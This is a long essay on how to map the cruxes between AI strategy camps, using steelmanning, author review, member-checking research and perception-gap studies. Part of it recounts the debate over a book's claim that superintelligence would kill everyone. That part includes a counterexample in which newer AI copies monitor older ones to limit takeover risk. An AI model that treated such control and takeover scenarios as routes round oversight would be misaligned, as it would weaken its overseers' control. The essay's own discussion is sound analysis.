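Zack M. Davis replied in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*. Davis would rather study the world than other people's models of it, and takes the same approach to criticism. Davis wants to hear about flaws in Davis's own ideas, and critics would find it harder to point them out if they first had to pass an ideological Turing test.

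On this account, repair is what people ordinarily do with a useful but imperfect suggestion. Programmers often accept a colleague's suggestion with changes, and they have no special name for this. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version exposes a real weakness, someone who only rebuts the original learns nothing. Davis quotes a 2008 remark by Steven Kaas that a person who wants to produce truth will fix opponents' arguments for them.

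In a later comment, Davis complained that by 2017 the same online community had reversed Kaas's advice only because Yudkowsky and Karnofsky had publicly opposed steelmanning. The complaint is a little unfair, because both had given reasons. Davis accepts one of them, that people who think they are improving an argument sometimes make it worse, and agrees that in that case they should try to pass the test first.

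One reader asked in the comments how anybody can strengthen a view they don't yet understand. Davis answered that understanding comes in degrees, and that people can often follow a text well enough to get something from it even if they couldn't have written it. Another commenter replied with the example of a writer who holds a position for five reasons. The writer omits one because it seems too obvious to mention, and two more because they are subtle and the post is already long. The remaining two change slightly when the writer puts them into words and again when a reader interprets them. A reader who then strengthens those two may still end up with a weaker case than the writer had, and will probably never find out without trying to pass the test.

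The example describes mapmaking better than Davis's programming analogy does. Programmers can run repaired code to see whether it works, but a mapmaker working only from a camp's published essays has no such check, and the reasons those essays omit are often the ones that members take for granted.

Another reader thought that steelmanning suits positions and the ideological Turing test suits people. Finding the strongest arguments for and against a claim helps work out whether it is true, regardless of who believes them. Persuading a particular person, or negotiating with a political bloc, requires knowing what they actually think. A further comment was that looking for the strongest argument without considering what people believe can waste time on something nobody believes and mislead people about what a group thinks. The distinction resolves most of the dispute for maps, because a crux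 map describes people and also invites its readers to judge positions.

A person can have one of the two skills without the other. Someone who replied to Bensinger had spent over an hour defending compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if the future is already settled, against a more religious opponent. At the very end, the opponent said that compatibilism had to be right in some sense, since God knows the future and humans still have free will, and that their real objection was to the misleading way of putting it. If the opponent had offered this version earlier, as a steelman, both would have seen that they were mostly arguing about wording. The same commenter could pass another opponent's ideological Turing test fairly well but couldn't construct a steelman of that person's view, and thought this was the obstacle to understanding it. A mapmaker may similarly be able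 to list a camp's reasons correctly without seeing why anybody finds them convincing.

JP Addison defended steelmanning in a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *In favor of steelmanning*. Addison imagines a friend who advises a sad person to get a dog, mostly because dogs are joyful. The sad person doesn't much like dogs and is unmoved. But the friend also mentions that a dog lying nearby makes the house feel less empty, and this gives the sad person the idea of getting a cat. Trying to reproduce the friend's view faithfully would have kept attention on how joyful dogs are. The cat is a good idea, but the friend never suggested it, so a map that put the friend in a pro-cat camp would be wrong.

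Addison recognises this, saying that the person who makes a steelman judges its strength and that the original holder should think of it as "fanfiction of your idea". Addison would try to understand the other person during the conversation, save the steelman for private thinking afterwards, and tell people which of the two they are getting. In the comments on *In favor of steelmanning*, Chana Messinger liked the comparison with fanfiction because it avoids implying that one can state other people's views better than they can. Addison also admits to often stopping at the steelman because passing the test is harder. Mapmakers face the same temptation, and readers can't tell from a polished paragraph whether its author stopped at the steelman.

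### What does "everyone dies" claim?

A 2025 dispute showed how hard it can be to tell which version of an argument its authors hold. In September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In the passage quoted on LessWrong, they add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every task of predicting and steering events.

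David Matolcsi took their statement literally in *The IABIED statement is not literally true* (2025) and offered a counterexample. In it, developers use something like today's methods to train an AI about as clever, cooperative and decent as his more sensible friends, then run billions of copies at a hundred times human speed. Together, these copies would soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war, and so would meet the book's definition of superintelligence. Matolcsi thinks they would probably not kill everyone if developers took precautions such as retiring each copy after a while and having newer copies watch older ones.

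Matolcsi accepts that nobody is likely to build a superintelligence this way, and that trying would be deeply irresponsible. The point was to find out whether the book claims that making superintelligence safe is almost impossible with present knowledge, or that it is almost impossible for developers who also have to stay ahead of less careful rivals. Matolcsi thought the book mixed the two claims and couldn't tell which one its authors would defend.

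Some readers found the exercise pedantic. One compared it to answering a warning that nuclear war would kill a billion people by pointing out that the missiles could all be fired into the ocean. Another suggested a generous reading in which "current techniques" includes AI companies' actual plans, which would rule out Matolcsi's careful collective. Even so, the post changed this second reader's view of the title from literally true to "basically reasonable".

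The generous reading makes the sentence easier to defend, but a mapmaker can't simply adopt it, because the two claims have different cruxes. Someone who thinks the problem is technical would want a halt even if only one cautious laboratory existed. Someone who thinks the problem is the race might accept a single international project with plenty of time. Without evidence of which claim Yudkowsky and Soares hold, a mapmaker who picks the more defensible one is steelmanning them, perhaps without noticing.

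Their own words show roughly how confident they are. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book on LessWrong, quotes their online answers to readers. They call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that such an AI kills everyone, but say the title does not express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, though a miraculous rescue is possible. They would therefore probably accept a restatement that said "almost certainly". The defence's writer puts the chance that everyone would die at only about 60%, so even a sympathetic reader's estimate is no guide to theirs.

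Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, went further in a comment on that defence. Nanda understood the book to be claiming a probability above 98%, which seemed unreasonable for such an uncertain question. A claim of more than 20% seemed "highly defensible" and enough to support many of the same conclusions. Nanda was criticising the authors' choice of claim, not describing their view. But a helpful mapmaker could easily turn the remark into the steelman that superintelligence has at least a one-in-five chance of killing everyone and that no one should take such a risk.

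The crux on the map would then move from how likely extinction is to how much risk people should tolerate, but there is little sign that the book's critics disagree with it about that. The philosopher Will MacAskill reviewed the book unfavourably, objecting that the proposed ban was very unlikely to happen and could do harm if governments carried it out badly. In a conversation that Bensinger published, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that, as he understood it, MacAskill puts the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5% and considers even that far too high. If the map had a row on whether a one-in-five risk of extinction is tolerable, both sides would probably give the same answer, and the map would omit their real disagreements, which are about the size of the risk and the effects of a ban.

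Someone could weaken the premises about AI further by arguing that even one chance in a sextillion of saving the whole future of humanity outweighs everything else. That argument would need almost no evidence about AI. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects this kind of argument, partly because people are very bad at reasoning about such tiny probabilities. Each step looks like a strengthening because the reader has to accept less about AI, but the last argument is worse than the one in the book.

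In an earlier post, Bensinger had himself misread MacAskill's review as saying that AI companies were sensible and that alignment was going well. Shlegeris called this a straw man and pointed to MacAskill's statement that the risk of takeover was "enormously important". Bensinger still thought the review was misleading, but he admitted he had been overconfident and said he should have asked MacAskill to choose between the possible positions instead of presenting a best guess. So someone who prefers the ideological Turing test to steelmanning can still fail it. MacAskill had not confirmed Shlegeris's account either.

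They also disagreed about which claim a critic should answer. Bensinger thought it mattered much more whether people supported monitoring and a possible slowdown than whether they put the risk at 20% or 50% or higher. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised a much stronger claim, so reviewers could fairly respond to that one. A map can record both claims if it keeps them separate. *The statement “IABIED” is true even if the book IABIED is mostly false* suggests a sensible division into the book's arguments, the claim in its title and the policy it recommends, since a reader may accept one and reject another.

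### What a map should report and what it may improve

An entry under a camp's name should report what its members hold, including what they recommend, how confident they are, their reasons and what would change their minds. The author can tidy the language and remove insults, but adding a premise changes the position being reported, even if it makes the argument work. If a step seems to be missing, the author can include a guess, label it as one and ask a member whether it is right.

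The best available argument belongs under the claim it supports, with the name of whoever constructed it. Readers who want to know whether to halt AI need such arguments, including any that no camp has thought of. *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity* says that a steelmanned argument is "properly yours" and that nobody should attribute it to the other person, even rhetorically. For the Build camp and the book, the labels might look like this:

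| Entry | Label |
|---|---|
| Rivals would almost certainly break an agreement to halt | Build's reason, in wording that members accept |
| If careful developers stopped, less careful ones would build the system | Step supplied by the mapmaker, later confirmed by members |
| Each year of delay costs lives that AI could save | Mapmaker's argument for continuing; not Build's reason |
| Building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would almost certainly kill everyone | Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, paraphrased; readers dispute whether it assumes a race |
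| A one-in-five chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt | Mapmaker's argument for a halt, adapted from a critic's comment; not the book's claim |

Each label must be in the same row as its entry, because readers copy single rows into slides and articles. "Some would argue" is too vague a label, because it doesn't show whether the mapmaker has met anyone who makes the argument. If Build members later adopt the argument about lives lost to delay, the mapmaker can move it under their name, with the date. The mapmaker should then ask them again whether they would still support a halt that rivals also observed.

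## What does review by the people described add, and what does it cost?

Author review means asking the people a map describes to correct it, before or after publication. For example, if a mapmaker sent Build's members the steelman about curing diseases, they could reply that they would still support a halt if rivals kept to it. Review can also reveal omissions that an ideological Turing test misses, such as Build's worry about the inspecting authority. A member asked what is missing from a list of Build's reasons is more likely to notice the omission than a judge looking for impostors.

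For the two invented camps, the procedure might run as follows.

1. The author chooses reviewers from each camp, including some the author doesn't know, and records how.
2. Reviewers read their own camp's entry first and then the whole map. The entry alone takes a few minutes, but only the whole map shows whether the author chose rows that suit the other side.
3. The author asks specific questions. Is this what you recommend? What probability would you give? Which row, if you changed your mind about it, would change your recommendation? Which of your main reasons is missing?
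4. If a reviewer objects, the author decides what to do, and has told everyone so in advance.
5. The author logs the original wording, the objection, the decision and the reason for it, and publishes the log with the map.

The wording of the questions matters. *Using qualitative Health Research methods to improve patient and public involvement* suggests asking patients whether the researcher understood what they meant, or whether they see themselves in the findings. A mapmaker likewise needs to ask both "Is this your own view?" and "Does this describe your camp?" Pause's thirty members, in their three groups of ten, might well answer yes to the second question about the composite of the majority answers in each row, even though all thirty would answer no to the first.

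### Four ways to arrange it

Private review corrects errors before anyone can copy them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a yearly guide to research programmes, not a crux map, but Arb faced a similar problem with about 70 entries. According to the guide's *Methodology* page, Arb asked ten friends in the field to review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 researchers for a quick review of the parts they knew best. Splitting the work this way makes it easier for busy people to say yes. However, readers can't see what private review changed, and an author's friends may share the author's blind spots.

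Inviting corrections from anyone after publication takes less work than review beforehand, and it reaches people the author would never have thought to ask. Arb Research invites readers to comment and promises to add or fix anything it missed or got wrong. In the comments on the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, one researcher corrected the section on their own project. Another reader suggested a public repository where people could propose changes to their own entries and everyone could see the history. But many people on a map will never learn that they are on it, and those who copied an entry before it was corrected will keep using the old version.

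An author could also use only direct quotations, which avoids errors of paraphrase and waiting for replies. Quotations can still mislead, as when Caplan quoted Krugman's sentence without its opening words, and an author can choose to quote a camp's most excitable member. Quotations also leave gaps, because few people publish what would change their minds.

When the author and a camp can't agree on an entry, the author can keep their own wording and print the camp's reply beside it, so readers can compare the two. Without limits, a reply tends to become an argument for the camp's position. The author could allow 100 words and ask that the reply address only whether the entry is accurate.

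An author can combine all four by quoting where possible, sending the draft to reviewers, printing any objection that remains and keeping a correction form open.

### What qualitative researchers have found

For decades, social scientists have taken transcripts and findings back to the people they studied, a practice called member checking or respondent validation. Guba (1981) thought it "the single most important action inquirers can take", and in 1985 he and Yvonna Lincoln called it the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility" (quoted in Lane and Bourdo, *The Dual Meaning of Trustworthiness*, 2026). Guba argued that researchers who study how people see things have no single outside reality to compare their account with, so they must compare it with what those people perceive. Whatever its merits for social science in general, this argument fits a crux map well, because an entry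 about Build's beliefs is right only if Build members hold those beliefs.

Guba also wanted researchers to document how members' feedback had changed the inquiry, but few do. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) complain in *Member checking* that publications seldom describe the procedure and its outcome in more than a sentence. David R. Thomas (2017) reviewed the literature and found little evidence that member checks improved findings, although he thought the checks were useful for getting participants' approval to quote them.

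Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe's *Interviewee Transcript Review* (2009) has one of the most detailed counts of the changes people make. They sent 51 senior figures in Canadian health care the transcripts of their own interviews. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of those made changes. They fixed 39 transcription errors, added or corrected 17 details such as names and dates, reworded 204 passages, added 43 statements and deleted 39. Only two people contributed significant new insights. Some interviewees admitted that they hadn't read the transcript carefully because it was too long. Hagens and colleagues concluded that, for accuracy alone, researchers would do better to check the recording themselves and then ask specific interviewees about any doubts.

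A transcript check shows whether someone recorded the words correctly, but a mapmaker needs to know whether an interpretation is right. Birt and colleagues tested an interpretation. They interviewed 63 people with melanoma about how they came to seek help, summarised the main themes in four pages, and posted the summary to 50 of them, leaving out 13 who had died, were too ill or might have moved. Twenty-eight returned it, and younger patients were less likely to reply. Most agreed with the statements, though a couple of people said two of the statements did not match their own experience. The researchers saw no need to redo the analysis.

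Smaller studies report equally few changes, but very different levels of participation. In *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, only two of the 15 interviewees asked to see their transcripts. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, seven of 31 participants checked theirs and four suggested minor changes, none of which affected the analysis. In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change in an adolescent eating disorder day programme*, 12 participants received a short summary of the results. Ten replied and none wanted changes, though two of the 12 were also the study's principal investigators. For *Understanding changes and stability in the long-term use of technologies by seniors*, researchers visited 25 of 33 older people at home to discuss the study's interpretations. The other eight had died, were unwell or had lost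 contact, so apparently nobody refused.

Fewer than half of the people took part in the review in all three studies that offered transcripts, while more than half did in all three that presented findings. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that brevity raised participation, but a mapmaker risks little by sending one page instead of eighty.

When nearly everyone agrees with the researchers' account of their views, the account may be right, or the participants may be deferring to the researchers. Birt and colleagues discuss the worry that patients accept a researcher's account as they would accept a doctor's decision. People who have argued about AI strategy in public for years seem less likely to defer, so their agreement would be better evidence that the account is accurate.

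Company reviews of AI indexes have produced much larger changes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose. Two team members scored each item independently, and the team then sent every company its draft scores with the reasons for them. Companies had a week to respond initially, and many then exchanged emails and held meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated 18.9 of the 100 items. Their scores rose by 9.71 points to an average of 40.69, so nearly a quarter of the average final score came from changes made during the review.

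Companies could update what they had disclosed, so not all of those changes corrected mistakes. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had tighter rules and let companies contest a score only by citing information that was public by a fixed date. Their rebuttals often exposed misunderstandings about what an item meant instead of raising the score. Finding such misunderstandings is also useful, because if Build members and the mapmaker understand "cooperation" differently, every answer in that row of the map is suspect.

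The companies had a stake in their scores, specific items to check and knowledge that the researchers lacked. Members of an AI camp would have all three if the map's author sent them separate statements about timelines, reasons and cruxes. Asking them to review a crux map may therefore produce more corrections than most member checks have, although nobody seems to have measured this.

### Objections from methodologists

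Critics of member checking disagree with its supporters mainly over who should decide when a participant rejects a finding. Lane and Bourdo report that Janice Morse argued in 2015 that disagreements with participants put researchers in an awkward position, and that a researcher's background in theory "must outrank the participant as a judge of the analysis". The sociologist Howard Becker took a similar view in 1986. He liked to let people read what he wrote about them, but if they disliked it, he thought honest social science came first.

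What review adds to a crux map depends on the claim being reviewed. Build members know better than the author why they favour building, but they may not know how many other members share that reason, and they have no special authority on whether it is a good one. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* makes the related point that participants are often poorly prepared to judge findings that researchers have anonymised and combined.

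Another criticism is that researchers frequently use member checking to make up for poor interviewing (McConnell-Henry, Chapman and Francis, 2011, *Member checking and Heideggerian phenomenology*). A mapmaker who hasn't read much of what Build has written could likewise send its members a sloppy draft and hope they will repair it. They will correct the errors they notice, but the mapmaker won't know enough to find the rest.

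People's views also change between the first conversation and the check. *‘Because my brain isn’t as active as it should be’* draws on interviews with people who have posterior cortical atrophy, a progressive brain condition. The researchers worried that participants might misremember what they had said, or feel differently by the time they saw the findings, so they presented the findings to two support groups for people with the same condition and their carers. The groups broadly recognised their own experiences. A mapmaker could likewise show an entry to camp members whose essays and interviews were not used to write it.

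### Who can speak for a camp?

A company can appoint someone to approve its entry in an index, but a camp usually has nobody with that authority. Even a company may not have a single position. Arb Research lists no public plan for aligning AI at OpenAI and notes that Boaz Barak, who works there, offers personal views. *Methodology* describes some research programmes as very coherent and others as "leaderless". Camps such as Pause and Build, whose members share little more than a recommendation, are more like the leaderless ones.

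A founder knows the camp's arguments and history, but may hold unusual versions of them and often wants the camp to look united. An official body can state its formal policy, but its members may support that policy for different reasons. A sample of members shows how views vary, if the author can say who counts as a member and someone with no interest in the result picks the sample.

*A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* (Rakowski, Cao Tien and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily people other than the researchers end up choosing the participants. The researchers took findings about hardship and wildlife crime around Pù Mát National Park in Vietnam back to 88 people in 18 sessions. Village heads recruited the villagers. The researchers told the park what sort of staff they wanted to meet, but the park made the final selection itself, and all nine who came were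 men. Readers can't rule out that the village heads or the park picked agreeable people, though nothing suggests they did. The sessions did bring in new opinions, since 52 of the 88 people had taken no part in the earlier fieldwork, and the researchers split villagers into men's and women's groups so that people would speak more freely.

A founder's approval can be misleading. Suppose a founder of Build thinks that cheating by rivals is the only obstacle to a halt. The author's first draft of Build's position says the same, and the founder approves it at once. An author who stopped there would print "endorsed by Build". This author also asks 60 people, drawn at random from the 600 who signed Build's founding letter, whether the draft states their own view. Of the 45 who reply, only 14 accept it. Most of the rest want to add that an authority able to inspect every large computing site would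 itself be dangerous.

The author adds this reason and sends the new draft to 60 different signatories, because people who asked for a change are likely to approve it. This time 46 reply and 38 accept the draft, but the founder objects.

| | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Approves | Objects |
| Signatories asked | 60 | 60 |
| Replied | 45 | 46 |
| Accepted | 14 | 38 |
| Share of those who replied | 31% | 83% |
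| Possible share of everyone asked | 23% to 48% | 63% to 87% |

The last row counts non-respondents first as refusals and then as acceptances. Even if every non-respondent had accepted the first draft, fewer than half of the sample would have endorsed it, while the revised draft has a majority under either count. The map can then record that of the 60 signatories asked, 46 replied and 38 accepted the entry as their own view, and that the founder rejects the reason about inspections. Signatories may be keener than other supporters, so the map should also include where the names came from.

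The author has to decide in advance how to count ambivalent answers. Madill and Sullivan (2017) examined difficult moments in member checks from three psychology projects and found that participants were sometimes ambivalent about the researchers' account and sometimes challenged it outright. A yes-or-no form would force an ambivalent camp member to pick one. Offering "accept", "accept with this change" and "not my view" avoids this and shows the author what to change.

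Even an accurate description can have a low acceptance rate if the camp is divided. If Pause's thirty members were split evenly into three groups and all read an accurate account of one group's view, only ten would accept it as their own. That 33% would be a sign that the camp needs three entries.

### What review costs, and some replies

Review takes time, although a deadline can limit the delay. The 2025 transparency index team set aside August and September for companies' responses, in a project that ran from January to December. Sometimes the author causes the delay. John Lane, who describes himself as a conflict avoider, sent Karmin Bourdo, a former school principal, his study of her school on 8 August. She read it and suggested a meeting the same day, but he didn't answer until 22 November. Lane and Bourdo recount that when they met, she had only minor factual corrections. A mapmaker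 can set a deadline, publish the map with unreviewed entries marked, and add late corrections afterwards.

Many people who are asked for a review never reply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 45 pieces of information about each of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% responded in any form, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), had a response rate of 36%. Counting silence as approval would have made both indexes look far better checked than they were. An author who hears nothing should print "no reply" and try a shorter question or another member of the camp.

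Reviewers may also press for softer wording. In the study by Hagens and colleagues, seven interviewees deleted statements, most of them opinions, and two of the seven removed particularly important or controversial comments. The project's ethics rules required the researchers to leave all of these out of their analysis. Most crux maps rely on published essays, which give the map's author more freedom. If Build's founder wrote last year that any halt would be surrender, the founder can't withdraw the sentence from the record but can say it no longer reflects their view, and the map's author can report both statements with their dates. Before starting private interviews, an author should agree with the interviewees on what they may withdraw.

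Some people object to giving those under criticism any say. Guba himself warned that members may reject an account for reasons of their own. Camps may also approve an account because it flatters them. The usual answer is that reviewers may correct the description but not the criticism. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* took a similar approach. Companies could argue for a different score and approved the published reports of what they disclosed, but the researchers decided the scores. The reports also mark where a company had disclosed something useful but the researchers thought it too little to earn a point.

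The rule works only if the author separates description from judgement before sending the draft. "Build is gambling that alignment will work out" mixes them, so members could fairly object to it, and the author could fairly refuse to drop it. The author could write three sentences instead. "Build members put the odds of alignment at about even" is a description, and members can correct the figure. "Build has published no method for achieving it" is a factual claim, though it may read as criticism, and members can refute it by producing the method. "Even odds are too poor to justify carrying on" is the author's own judgement, and members who disagree can have their reply printed beside it.

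## Do maps written inside one camp distort the other in a consistent direction?

A reader who distrusts one map can consult several others, and the errors will partly cancel out if the authors err in different directions. But if authors from the same camp all err the same way, the distortion is systematic, and each new map seems to confirm the last without correcting it.

Build's members put the odds of successful alignment at about even. Suppose twelve Pause authors each write a map, and all get this figure wrong. If six put it too high and six too low, a reader who averages them may come close to Build's actual figure. If ten put it too high, Build will look complacent in almost every map. If each error were equally likely to be high or low, ten or more would be high only about 2% of the time. Three maps would be very weak evidence of a consistent bias, because three random errors all lean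 the same way a quarter of the time. The calculation assumes that the authors work independently, but authors in one camp read each other's work.

To show that the distortion comes from belonging to a camp, a researcher would also need Build's maps of Pause, and maps of both camps by people in neither, who may make the same mistakes. The researcher would then compare each map with the answers of the members it describes. Nobody seems to have done this for AI strategy, but psychologists have done something similar for American politics, using people's guesses about their opponents instead of maps.

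### What partisans believe about each other

*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared what people on each side of a dispute believe with what others think they believe. The abortion study questioned 52 members of campus groups and later 88 psychology students with strong views. One question was whether more women would die from illegal abortions if the courts restricted legal ones. All the pro-choice students said yes, as did 82% of the pro-life students, but the pro-choice students guessed that only 25% of their opponents would. A map based on that guess would list the expected deaths as a crux, although most students on both sides expected them.

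In the second study, 23 liberals, 20 conservatives and 16 people in the political middle read about a 1986 incident in New York's Howard Beach neighbourhood, in which a passing car killed a young Black man fleeing white pursuers. They judged statements about the case, then guessed how the liberals and conservatives would judge the same statements. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 (hardest on the victim) to 100 (hardest on the pursuers).

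| | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 63 | 54 | 9 |
| Guessed by liberals | 69 | 32 | 37 |
| Guessed by conservatives | 73 | 37 | 36 |
| Guessed by people in the middle | 74 | 33 | 41 |

Liberals, conservatives and people in the middle all expected the conservatives to side against the victim, but on average the conservatives leaned slightly towards him. None of the 20 conservatives was as hard on him as people had expected the average conservative to be. Conservatives misjudged each other almost as badly as liberals misjudged them, and people in the middle exaggerated the gap between the two sides most, so hostility to the other side can't be the whole explanation. People seem to share a picture of what a partisan must think, and to apply it even to their own side. If a mapmaker asks a Build member to describe Build, the member may therefore give the same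 caricature as an outsider would. This is another reason to ask members whether an entry states their own view.

The students also misjudged people's reasons for their views. In both studies they thought political ideology had influenced other people more than themselves. When Robinson and colleagues asked how much the likely consequences of restricting abortion had shaped people's views, the pro-life activists averaged 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but the pro-choice activists had guessed 2.3 for them.

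The samples were small and made up of Stanford students, some of whom may have pictured the most typical-seeming conservative instead of the average one. The students also didn't exaggerate every difference. When asked whether most unwanted babies would find adoptive parents, 57% of the pro-life students and 12% of the pro-choice students said yes, a slightly wider gap than either side had predicted.

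A much larger study, *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), found that liberals exaggerated most. In it, 2,212 visitors to a research website answered questions about five moral concerns, some as themselves and some as a typical liberal or conservative would. People knew which side cared more about each concern but greatly overestimated the difference. On a six-point scale, the average real difference was 0.57 and the average guess was 1.41. Even people who described themselves as strongly liberal and strongly conservative differed by only 0.98.

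Liberals were the least accurate about both sides, but the size of their error depended on the moral concern. On questions about how relevant harm is to moral decisions, the real gap between the two sides was 0.57. Conservatives guessed 0.58 and liberals guessed 1.78. On purity, which covers disgust and spiritual concerns, the real gap was 0.69, and conservatives exaggerated it slightly more than liberals did (1.53 against 1.39). Graham and colleagues also warn that their volunteers did not represent the country. Conservatives who visit a website like theirs may know more liberals than most conservatives do, which would help them guess what liberals think.

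Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019), in *The Perception Gap*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,100 American adults just after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans thought that 55% of their opponents held extreme views, when only about 30% did. According to VOA, Republicans thought almost half of Democrats believed that "most police are bad people", but the actual figure was 15%. More in Common, the organisation behind that study, surveyed 5,005 people after the 2024 election. Deseret News (2024) reports that Republicans greatly underestimated Democrats' pride in being American, and that Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' willingness to admit the country's weaknesses.

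The 2019 figures cannot show which party understands the other better, because Republicans and Democrats guessed about different statements. Republicans estimated how many Democrats wanted completely open borders, for instance, while Democrats estimated how many Republicans agreed that racism still exists. Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of topics affects the size of the gap.

Another problem is that people overestimate small percentages of almost anything. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues point out in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* (2022) that observers overestimate even the share of blue marbles among mostly red ones. Someone with no idea of the answer may say 50%, so guesses about a true figure of 15% will tend to be too high even without prejudice. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Kardosh and Sklar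 argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026) that uncertainty is only part of it, because rare things also attract attention and stay in the memory.

Uncertainty could explain much of the error about the police. It explains the average of 55% less well, because uncertainty should pull guesses towards 50%, not past it. It also doesn't explain the results of the two earlier studies, which used rating scales. Unsure people would tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, which would make the two sides look more alike. People therefore seem to exaggerate the differences, although the 2019 percentages probably overstate how much.

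Sorting people into groups may be enough to produce some exaggeration of their differences. Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012) cite eight studies, published between 1972 and 2006, on how categorising people affects perceived polarisation, and note that people often perceive more polarisation than there is. A crux map could have this effect because it sorts people into camps before the reader has met any of them.

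### How AI strategists differ from voters

Mapmakers should be more accurate than the students in these studies, who guessed what strangers thought, because mapmakers can read their opponents' essays and send them questions. Exaggeration is also harder to define when a dispute has several dimensions. Liberals and conservatives can be more or less extreme along one familiar line, but a Pause author could exaggerate Build's position in different ways, by overstating its confidence about alignment or its fear of rivals.

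Expertise in AI may not help much with understanding other people's views of it. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, people with doctorates misjudged public opinion by 27%, and people who had left school without a diploma by 28%. Yudkin and colleagues found that Democrats with postgraduate degrees were three times as inaccurate about Republicans as Democrats who had not finished high school, and suggest that highly educated Democrats may have fewer friends who disagree with them. Someone at an AI safety organisation who mostly meets people from such organisations may have the same problem.

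A small camp is also easier to misjudge from a few examples. If a camp has forty published writers and one of them writes a third of its essays, an outsider who reads at random may mistake that person's views for the camp's.

### Sceptics and critics describing people who fear catastrophe

Robin Hanson, an economist who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe soon, recorded fourteen conversations about the risk and drew conclusions from them in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*. He saw a great diversity of opinion on all sides, but thought the best single explanation for it was how far people "other" AIs, treating them as a rival group to humans. He wrote that people who feel more partial to humans also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt. He took this pattern as evidence because he thought it would otherwise be hard to explain.

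But these fears could also go together because someone who thinks that today's training methods could produce a mind with almost any goal has grounds for all of them, whatever they feel about humans. A reader who commented on Hanson's post suggested that the real disagreement was about whether such systems would have values at all. Nobody thinks, for example, that "grey goo" (imaginary machines that consume everything to copy themselves) values growth. Another reader said that worried people fear the variety of possible AIs and don't assume that all AIs share some essence.

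Hanson's account also fits the published arguments poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction to superintelligence built with something like current techniques, and a dislike of AIs as such would not explain that condition. Hanson may still be right about why some people find the argument appealing, but partiality is not the reason they give. He also examined his own motives. He wrote that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of strange minds but doesn't obviously make him wrong, and the people he described could say the same about their partiality to humans.

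Schneier and Sanders also explain different camps' views in different ways. In *AI Risks* they agree with the reformers, who worry about present harms such as racist policing and biased hiring. They call these concerns well documented and urgent, and say many reformers know what it feels like to be harmed by an algorithm. They attribute the doomsayers' views partly to a philosophy fashionable among the rich, and the warriors' views partly to money.

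Their choice of examples widens the difference. They name Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among the doomsayers, but illustrate the camp's motives with Elon Musk and the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. Medo, the commenter who had objected to their account of timelines, also asked what Musk's policy ideas on unrelated subjects had to do with AI risk. Medo thought this seemed like an attempt to discredit the concern by association.

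Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, make the most sweeping claim about motives. According to TIME, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that they think lie behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that the framework behind much of this pursuit is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century" and that many of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain.

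Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* answers that each of these philosophies contains a variety of views, and that one adherent's opinion on one subject does not show what the others think about everything else. Its writer adds that, in his experience, people building new technologies in Silicon Valley do not base their daily decisions on abstract thoughts about the distant future. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports a different objection from some researchers who study catastrophic risk. They call the accusation unfair and say that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people working on it believe.

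Some of the dispute comes from applying the paper to people its claim does not cover. Globaia, which has published a simplified summary of the paper, notes that the claim concerns the ideologies driving the race to build AGI, and that not everyone associated with those ideologies holds all the views described. But Bristow and colleagues found that some critics trace all concerns about alignment to eugenics. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence, so a motive for building it cannot explain their recommendation. People who want to build AGI and people who want to ban it may well share some intellectual ancestors, but readers cannot infer from that history what either group believes now.

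A label covering seven ideologies can also lead to the composite error. If 70% of a group held each of seven beliefs, and the beliefs were unrelated, only about 8% would hold all seven. Real beliefs cluster, so the true share would be higher, but nobody can tell how much higher without asking people about all seven.

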